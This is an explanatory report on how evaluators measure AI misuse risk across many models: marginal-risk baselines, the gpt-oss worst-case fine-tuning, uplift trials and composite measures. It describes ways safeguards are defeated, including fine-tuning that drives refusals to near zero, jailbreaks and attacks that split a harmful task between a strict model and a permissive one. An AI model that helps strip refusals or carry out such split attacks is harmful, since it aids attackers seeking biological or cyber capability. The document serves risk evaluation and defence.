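OpenAI's decision to release two open-weight models in August 2025 is the most detailed public example of a release decision based partly on marginal risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions. The first, about absolute capability, was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model, meaning train it further, to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a High model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, so the baseline was other open models.

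Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they also trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a system to find hidden text.

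On a test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have measured the effect of a safeguard that attackers could remove.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions.

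| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experts' own protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
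| Average of four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

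OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and OpenAI released the weights.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned their own model, gpt-oss, but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, so they underestimated what attackers could get from those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

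The use of o3 is a bigger problem. The public could use o3 only with OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, whereas people can run gpt-oss privately. Comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refuses is appropriate only if attackers could already use all of o3's capabilities. If they couldn't, the baseline was too high and the estimate of marginal risk too low. This matters less for cybersecurity, where Wallace and colleagues used the public version of o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

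The baseline also changed during the work. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after the SecureBio analysis was complete, so that analysis includes only one of the three open-weight competitors. Wallace and colleagues also did not test gpt-oss in combination with other models, although they list this among the methods that might have improved its results.

No later open-weight release seems to have come with a published study of this kind. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, for instance, left the model's trained refusals in place. The nearest successor is a set of procedures that Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should set more cautious capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because they can't rely on controlling access after release.

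### Trials with human participants

Benchmarks can't show what people manage to do with a model, so some researchers run controlled trials, most of which compare a group that has access to AI with a group that doesn't. Researchers usually call the difference between the groups uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. The trials differ in which models the AI group gets.

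Anthropic's 2025 trials measured one model at a time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares several such studies, reports that the trials found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4.

Two trials published in February 2026 let participants use several models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off, and could switch between models or use several at once.

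Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people finished. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a moderate reduction or a large increase. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

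The result may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore show a larger effect, although participants would still have to do the work by hand.

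*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer, and found a much larger effect. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and the AI group could use models from several companies. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. Four of the tests had expert results for comparison, and on three of them novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

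Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. Safeguards didn't seem to be the main obstacle, because 89.6% of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

Even a precise measure of uplift doesn't measure absolute risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Uplift at laboratory tasks doesn't change how many people want to cause an outbreak, and anyone who wants to still has to complete other steps.

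### Access to one model and access to all of them

A trial that gives people one model and a trial that gives them every current model test different treatments, and neither shows how much one model adds to the others. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 20% with model A, and 20% with model B. A single-model trial would find that A adds 10 percentage points. But if A and B give much the same help, perhaps 22% succeed with both, so A adds only 2 points for people who already have B. If A and B are good at different parts of the task, perhaps 40% succeed with both, so A adds 20 points for people who already have B.

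Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize single-model trials for preventing participants from checking one model's answer against another's or using one model to get past another's safeguards. In their own trial, about half of the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

To find A's marginal contribution directly, researchers would have to compare a group that has every current model with a group that has every model except A. Neither trial did this, and it would be expensive. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 people per group, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500 per group. One model adds less when its substitutes are better, so the trial has to be larger.

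Model releases during the trials provide only weak evidence about how much a new model adds to those already available. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and they made it available to participants. They found no significant effect on the results, as one would expect if the new model added little. However, only 11% of participants used it, and it wasn't randomly assigned. In the laboratory trial, GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Participants therefore had access to whatever three companies were offering at the time, so nobody can repeat the treatment exactly.

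A single-model trial is still useful when people have no comparable alternative, for example just after a big jump in capability. A trial with all current models is better for estimating how much AI as a whole helps a group of attackers. Developers deciding whether to restrict one model need to know how much it adds to what attackers can do with all the others. For now, they have to infer this from benchmarks.

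### When the baseline moves

Suppose a rule allows developers to release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk of the best model then available. If ten releases in a row each add the full 5%, every release passes, but the risk rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). After 15 releases, it has more than doubled.

Ten releases needn't take long, since Anthropic, Z.ai and Moonshot alone released at least five models between June and November 2026. Evaluators might not notice a 5% increase, because the uncertainty on some of the gpt-oss tests was several percentage points wide. Each developer could honestly report no significant difference from the previous model while the total kept rising.

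The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also warns that an irresponsible developer could release a dangerous model and raise the baseline for everyone else. Some companies' safety frameworks let them lower their own safeguards in response to such a release. Wallace and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own method and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of open-weight releases gradually reaches dangerous levels.

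*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more bluntly that the concept has become an accepted way to justify unacceptable risks. For example, if three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one of them stopped, it would fall to 96%. Each developer could therefore truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points to the total risk.

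Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new train usually replaces an old one, but new AI models are often available alongside the old ones. Even a rule that allowed no increase in risk per model therefore wouldn't stop accidents from growing with use.

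A fixed-date baseline prevents the creep. If the limit were 5% above the models of 2023, the first release in the example would pass, but the second would fail because it would be 10.25% above the baseline. However, a careful developer may have to hold back a model while others release similar ones with weaker protections. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that companies could keep this up without industry-wide or international standards. It also notes that a fixed baseline doesn't account for threats changing for reasons unrelated to AI. And if people can already download an equally capable model, holding one back may prevent very little harm.

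Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers could also report both figures. In the clinic example, there are 14 more break-ins a year than there would be with 2023 models, but withdrawing the new model would prevent only one of them if all its users switched to the best competitor.

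## Combining the results of several models into one measure

Testing a whole option set produces many scores, but people judging whether a threat is growing usually want one number. A composite measure combines the results of several models into that number. Evaluators can calculate it in several ways, and the resulting values for the same three models can differ by a factor of more than six.

### Four measures for the same three models

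Suppose 10,000 people a month each ask an AI model for help breaking into one computer system, and the option set contains models A, B and C. Testers send the same harmful requests to all three models and get these results.

| Model | Complies with | Correct when it complies | Success rate | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 70% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 18% | 5% |

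The success rate is the compliance rate multiplied by the share of compliant answers that are correct. C is the least capable model, but it succeeds ten times as often as A because it refuses much less. This calculation is valid only if testers check correctness on the requests the model answered. If they take the figure from a separate capability test, they are assuming that the answered requests are about as hard as the test.

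Let p be a model's success rate, u its share of use, and n the number of people who ask it for harmful help. The four measures are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate | max(p) | 18% |
| Chance that at least one model succeeds | 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)(1 − p_C), if failures are independent | 24.3% |
| Usage-weighted average | Sum of u × p | 3.66% |
| Expected number of harmful outcomes | Sum of n × p | 366 a month |

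The highest success rate among the models is a suitable measure for attackers who commit to one model, such as a skilled team that builds its tools around a model on its own servers. The model's number of users matters little if one successful team could do enormous damage. However, the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. If 20 models all had a true success rate of 10%, and testers sent each of them 250 requests, the highest measured rate would typically be between 13% and 14%. Testing the top model again on new requests would correct this.

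The chance that at least one model succeeds applies to someone who tries every model and can recognise a working answer. A person who wants an exploit can test it by running the code, but a novice trying to grow a virus may not know for weeks whether the answer was right. Someone who accepts the first answer they get does a little worse than 24.3%. Under the same independence assumption, they get correct help for 23.6% of requests if they try A, then B, then C, and for 21.0% in the opposite order.

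*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 15 models on a harmless task. At least one model chose the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and the most common answer among the 15 was right on only 84.3%. A user who couldn't check the answers would therefore have had no obvious way to reach 98.4%.

This measure also depends on how many times people try each model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports tests of five models on 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful response to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Collecting more answers per query also changed which models looked safest.

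In the invented example, ten independent tries with A would succeed for about 17% of requests, almost as many as one try with C. But if A only ever helps with the same 1.8% of requests, and does so every time, extra tries add nothing. Evaluators would have to repeat requests to see where a real model falls between these extremes, and they should report the number of attempts with the result.

The usage-weighted average is the better choice for accidents, where people ask whatever model they already use. The evaluator has to count wrong answers instead of correct ones, though, because wrong answers to health questions are the ones that may cause harm. If A, B and C answered every health question with the accuracy shown in the table, they would be wrong 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, for a weighted average of 20.5%. Greater accuracy makes a model more dangerous in the break-in example but safer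 here, so one composite can't cover both kinds of harm.

The expected number of harmful outcomes suits fraud and other common harms, where the total matters. In the break-in example, A contributes 126 outcomes a month, B contributes 150 and C contributes 90. An evaluator who looked only at the most popular model and the most permissive one would miss B, the largest contributor. If the number of people asking doubled, the expected number would rise from 366 to 732, while the average would stay at 3.66%.

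An evaluator can also combine measures when users differ. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people try all three models and can recognise a working answer, while the rest ask only their usual model. The 1,000 would account for about 243 successes and the other 9,000 for about 329, or 572 in total, so a tenth of the people would cause more than two-fifths of the harm.

### Models that fail on the same requests

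The figure of 24.3% assumes that the models fail independently, so B and C are no more or less likely to fail on a request that A failed on. Without that assumption, the evaluator can only say that the chance of at least one model succeeding is between 18% and 25.8%. The lower bound is C's success rate, the highest of the three, and applies if A and B succeed only on requests where C also succeeds. The upper bound is the sum of the three rates and applies if no two models succeed on the same request.

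That range is narrow enough to be useful, but it widens quickly as more models are added. If 20 models each succeed 6% of the time and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 71%. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

Real models tend to fail together. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines commercial services for recognising spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, three services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they all failed on 12.9%. On a set of Chinese-language reviews called WAIMAI, all three services would have failed on about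 0.3% of the texts if their errors had been independent, but they all failed on 6.5%.

Toups and colleagues use a hiring example to show why an average error rate can't reveal whether several models fail the same people. Three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers. If no two companies reject the same candidate, everyone gets at least two offers. The average error rate is 20% in both cases.

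Part of the explanation is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose A, B and C all fail on two-thirds of the break-in requests, and each succeeds on the rest at three times its overall rate. Even if the models are independent within each group of requests, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 24.3% to 21.4%. Toups and colleagues tried a similar explanation on their data and found that, for it to fit, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly three and a half times as hard as average. They consider those values quite extreme and suspect that shared training data and methods also contribute, but they knew too little about the commercial systems to test this.

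*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

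Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but a calculation that assumed independence would still greatly underestimate how many applicants get no interview.

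Models' forecasting errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Before language models existed, Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in failures.

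A job applicant is worst off when every system fails, but a defender wants every system to fail on a harmful request. Correlated failures therefore make this measure look better, as long as the individual success rates stay the same. If A, B and C tend to fail on the same requests, the chance that at least one helps falls from 24.3% towards 18%.

The same correlation means that models also tend to succeed on the same requests. In the example, all three models would help with about 0.02% of requests if their successes were independent, but with up to 1.8% if A's and B's successes all fell within C's. Restricting any single model would achieve nothing for those requests. For accidents, correlated errors make a second opinion less useful, because a patient who checks one model's bad advice with another may get the same advice again.

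Shared weaknesses could also make attacks easier. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure them. The measure is the smallest number of different attacks that together break a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. If one attack breaks all of A, B and C, the result is 1/3, and if each model needs its own attack, the result is 1. Groups of models trained on the outputs of a common "teacher" model scored lower than the groups they came from. The result shows how much effort an attacker can reuse across models. It would complement the four composites but couldn't replace them, because it leaves out usage and the harm that follows an attack.

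Most of this evidence comes from harmless tasks. Refusals may overlap less between models than wrong answers do, because developers make different choices about what their models refuse. For example, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests but none of the exploit-building tasks, so a stricter model could have failed on quite different tasks.

Toups and colleagues record their results in a table with one row per case and one column per model, marking each failure. Anyone who sends the same harmful requests to every model can build such a table and count the requests that at least one model fulfilled. This takes no extra tests, but it requires each model's result for each request, because evaluators can't calculate the overlap between models from the averages that developers publish.

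### What existing dashboards measure

Several groups already test many models together, mostly to compare them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents a public dashboard organised around the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers 18 models and 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks, grouped under four risks: biological, chemical and similar weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Each model gets a score out of 100, and a higher score means a safer model.

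The testers reword each item, make it more or less formal, change how it frames the request, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also place the request in an invented work setting with documents and an earlier conversation. The average view uses all these versions. The worst-case view takes a model's lowest score on each item and averages these across items.

"Worst case" here means the least favourable wording for one model, not the worst model in the set. Worst-case scores can differ widely between models with similar averages. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash average 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 49.3. Across the 18 models, the worst-case score is 14 to 37 points lower than the average.

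Some of that drop may be chance. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each of five versions safely, it would score 95 on the average view but only 77 on the worst-case view, even though no wording was worse than the others. The versions also aren't perfectly equivalent. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample tested the same harm as the originals, and only 67% did for manipulation. A persistent attacker could exploit random variation as well as a real weakness, so the worst-case view is still more relevant to misuse than the average.

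The dashboard also has a slider that controls how much a model's general capability counts. With s as the safety score, c as the capability score and w as the weight on capability, the formula is

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

At w = 0 the score depends only on safety, and at w = 1 only on lack of capability. If A, B and C have safety scores of 98, 90 and 40 (the percentage of harmful requests they refuse), and their correctness of 90, 60 and 30 stands in for capability, then at w = 0.5 A scores 31, B 60 and C 53. A drops from first place at w = 0 to last, although it has by far the lowest success rate.

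This happens because the formula gives a high score only to models that are both safe and incapable. A model does harm only if it complies with a harmful request and answers correctly, so being safe *or* incapable should be enough for a good score. Multiplying compliance by correctness captures this, unlike the slider. Capability may still be worth counting separately, because safeguards can fail and model A would succeed 90% of the time if it stopped refusing. But that score would measure what might happen after a jailbreak, and evaluators should keep it separate from a measure of what happens now.

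Emmerson and colleagues grade individual models or summarise one company's models, but they don't report a risk for all the models together. They ran the same items on all 18 models and made their data public, so another researcher could take the lowest score on each item across models and calculate how often at least one model behaves badly. In a survey, only 10 of 21 people who tried the dashboard said they understood what a score does *not* represent, so a combined figure would need a clear label.

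*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) ranks models by their average pass rate across ten safety policies, which cover subjects from hate speech to professional advice. Contreras, who works for Aymara, used the company's testing tool to generate 25 prompts for each policy, and an AI judge marked every response as a pass or a fail. The models' average pass rates ranged from 86.2% to 52.4%. Across all the models, the average was 95.7% for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation.

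An average that counts each of the 20 models equally describes someone who picks a model at random. Weighting A, B and C equally would give 8.6%, more than twice the usage-weighted figure. Equal weighting also counts a privacy failure as much as help with weapons. Twenty-five prompts are too few to establish that a model is reliable, because a model that passed all of them could still plausibly fail about 11% of the time. Contreras's results are useful for choosing a model to build a product on, but they don't show how much harm the 20 models enable together.

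The Center for AI Safety also gives each model a risk index on its AI Dashboard, and its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model at the time. For misuse, the least safe model matters more. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring the risk from a set of models. It sorts 18 models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow calls for stronger protections and red for stopping development or release. It found that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, which covers even the most dangerous model tested. It also reported that "most models" stayed in the green zone for self-replication, but this is much less informative because one model outside the zone might be enough to create the risk.

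The closest thing to a regularly published composite comes from Concordia AI, which tracks models from 15 leading developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, its platform follows the highest risk index any model has reached so far. In the year before its first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, this maximum rose 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The platform also lists models that no other model beats on both capability and lack of safety. A, B and C would all be on such a list, since the less capable of any two is more willing.

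Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a report for the first quarter of 2026 and a second version of the platform in July, with risk indices rising severalfold. But a measure that keeps the highest score so far can never fall. That is reasonable for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, but it overstates the current risk when a company withdraws a closed model or fixes its safeguards. The charts in the UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also follow the best model so far, but they track only capability, so a more capable model raises the line even if it refuses every harmful request.

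Murray and colleagues have published something nearer to the expected number of harmful outcomes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, each with the same basic structure:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

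The researchers started with estimates for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change each factor in one of the nine scenarios, given the AI's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Language models playing the role of experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios. The researchers drew many random values from these estimates to get a range for the total harm. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI at the time increased the expected harm.

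A measure that includes damage is better than a simple count of break-ins, since 366 break-ins at small clinics and 366 at power stations would do very different amounts of damage. But Murray and colleagues model attackers who have AI of a given capability, and don't consider which model the attackers use, what it refuses or which other models they could switch to. They also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success.

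No company, government or research group appears to regularly publish a measure of risk for a whole option set that accounts for how much people use each model and how much the models' failures overlap. Concordia's maximum is a step towards such a measure, and would be more useful alongside an estimate of how many people use the model that produced that maximum.

### Where the numbers go wrong

Evaluators rarely have the usage data needed for two of the four measures. Companies may publish how many people use their products, but evaluators need to know where people send harmful requests, and those people probably favour permissive models. If the shares for A, B and C were 20%, 30% and 50%, instead of 70%, 25% and 5%, the average would be 11.2%, about three times as high, even though no model had changed. Open-weight models running on private computers leave no records that a developer could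 share. Bengio and colleagues note that there is only limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are, so evaluators can't easily check their estimates against actual harm.

Without data on the shares, evaluators can calculate the average under several plausible sets of shares and publish all the results. If a conclusion holds whether model C receives 5% or 50% of harmful requests, the missing data doesn't matter much. Otherwise, a single figure would give readers false confidence.

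Combining published scores without rerunning the tests can also get even the order of the models wrong, because developers test differently. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their safety policies, while most other developers don't. Even when two developers both publish a compliance rate, one may have used blunt requests and the other subtle ones. Anthropic's figures for a single model differed elevenfold between its programming interface and its website. If A's 2% compliance rate came from the more favourable kind of test and the true gap were that large, its rate on the other kind would be 22%. Its success rate would then be 19.8%, and A would replace C as the most dangerous model in the set.

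Averages can also improve while the most dangerous option gets worse. Suppose the developers of A and B halve the models' compliance rates, to 1% and 5%. Meanwhile, a new version of C complies as often as before but gives correct answers 50% of the time instead of 30%.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Usage-weighted average | 3.66% | 2.88% |
| Expected harmful outcomes a month | 366 | 288 |
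| Highest success rate | 18% | 30% |
| At least one succeeds, if independent | 24.3% | 32.7% |

The first two measures fall by about a fifth, even before counting anyone who leaves A or B for C. For common fraud by people who stick with their usual model, that would be a real improvement. But a determined attacker is much better off than before, and wouldn't care that A and B had become stricter.

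In Concordia's 2025 figures, the GPT and Claude families kept consistently low risk indices, while Grok's rose sharply for loss of control and Hunyuan's for biological risks. An average weighted towards the most popular assistants could have stayed almost flat in a year when the maximum reached a record in all four areas.

Toups and colleagues found a related problem with improving a single system. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment service became more accurate on the WAIMAI reviews. It fixed 78 cases that all three services had got wrong, but it also introduced 78 new ones, so the total didn't change. Safety training could have the same weakness if it mainly teaches A to refuse requests that B or C will answer. To find out, the developer would have to check the newly refused requests against the other models' results.

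## Testing models that are used together

The four composite measures all assume that one model handles a whole task. Someone who splits a task between models can do far better than those measures predict. In one experiment, two models succeeded 42.7% of the time as a pair, though neither succeeded more than 3.3% of the time alone. To find such effects, evaluators have to test models together and rule out more ordinary explanations for the pair's success.

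### The design of a combination test

The 42.7% comes from Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which they posted in June 2024 and published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their set-up has a set of models M, a limit of N rounds and a success test r, where r(o) = 1 if an output o is what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. In each round, the attacker looks at everything the models have produced so far, picks a model from M and sends it a request. The attacker wins as soon as an output passes the test, and loses after N rounds without one.

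If M contains only one model, this is an ordinary misuse test. An evaluator can therefore run the same test with one model and then with two, and compare the results.

The simulated attacker must have limited abilities. Otherwise it could write a harmful program itself and ask any model to copy it out, and the test would count this as a success even though the model hadn't helped. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the attacker's strategy in advance and running it automatically on every task.

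In most of the pairs tested, a strong model with strict refusals did the harmless-looking parts of the task and a weaker model that refused less often produced the harmful result, so nobody had to jailbreak the strong model.

### Why the test needs two controls

A pair of models may do well only because the weaker one could have done the task alone. The first control checks for this by giving each model the whole task in one attempt. Splitting a task into parts can also help even when the same model does every part, so the second control splits the task in the same way and gives all the parts to one model.

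One of the experiments shows that the first control can be misleading by itself. The task was to write tweets that would turn a particular person against a politician, with GPT-4 simulating that person's reactions. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, succeeded 47.3% of the time in one attempt, 68.0% when it did all the parts itself, and 71.7% with help from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model. Opus therefore added only 3.7 percentage points, which is about the size of the statistical error. Using only the first control would have given a gain of 24.4 points.

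Dividing the task can also make a single model worse. On a programming task, Mistral's success rate fell from 24.3% in one attempt to 17.0% with the task divided. An evaluator who ran only the second control there would have overstated the pair's gain by about 7 points. The fair comparison is therefore with the best result that either model achieved alone, under either control:

gain = combined success rate − best single-model success rate.

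This gain measures complementarity. It can't be negative for a perfect attacker, who could ignore the second model. If a fixed strategy has a negative gain, the evaluator should conclude that the strategy didn't help, not that the extra model made anyone safer.

### Results for code with hidden flaws

The programming task was to write software that does a stated job but contains a deliberate security flaw. Jones and colleagues paired each of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws, for 300 cases. An output counted as a success only if the program did its job and an attacker could exploit the flaw. Used alone, Claude 3 Opus scored zero under both controls because it refused every request.

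| Weaker model | Alone, one attempt | Alone, task divided | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

The first two gains are much too large to be due to chance. The third could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.6 times its standard error (if the errors in the two rates are independent). With Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, Mixtral succeeded 24.3% of the time, no better than it did alone.

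The second control also shows that fewer refusals by Llama 2 70B don't fully explain why the pair did better. Llama refused 46.3% of requests in one attempt but only 1.7% when it worked with Opus. When it did all the parts itself, it refused only 3.0% of the time but succeeded on just 3.3% of cases, so it still lacked ability that Opus supplied in the pair.

Company rules that assume a second permissive model adds nothing would miss gains like these. But even when the gain is large, withdrawing the strong model may prevent little. Llama 2 70B succeeded 39.3% of the time with Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, so an attacker who lost access to Opus could have used Sonnet for the harmless part of the work, and the success rate would have fallen by only 3.4 percentage points. To estimate what a restriction on Opus would achieve, an evaluator has to compare the best combination that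 includes Opus with the best one that doesn't.

### How far to trust the results

Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems and suggested the flaws, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Jones and colleagues say that having experts label all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and that even some experts struggled to judge correctness without a language model's help. Random mistakes by GPT-4 would probably affect pairs and single models alike, but if it was biased toward code written partly by Opus, that would inflate the gain and the controls wouldn't reveal it.

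Another of their experiments is reassuring on this point because the researchers labelled the results themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which system had made each image. They tested whether an image generator with strict rules and a weaker one without them could together make explicit images of adults. On three sets of 100 requests, the pair beat the best single model by 10, 28 and 42 points. On 130 hacking tasks, where GPT-4 was again the judge, the best pair succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the best single model.

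A bigger problem is that these tests date from April and May 2024, and every model in them is now far behind the best available. The design is still useful, but the percentages don't describe what a pair of models could do in December 2026.

### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have published results from the same tests on this year's leading models. The closest extension is *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), who later added GPT-5. They point out that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues provided. An attacker doesn't need a second model if the strong model does the whole job when asked, so repeating the tests would require new tasks.

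Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that weak models got wrong, a safety-trained model refused, and several strong, compliant models answered the same way. This left 50 multiple-choice biology questions, about 1% of the candidates. They paired strong models with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that did little better than guessing. They also tried several kinds of jailbreak on each strong model, with the same limit of 12 requests per question.

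| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | With Qwen2.5-7B | Gain over best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% | 17.4 points |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% | 12.1 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% | None |

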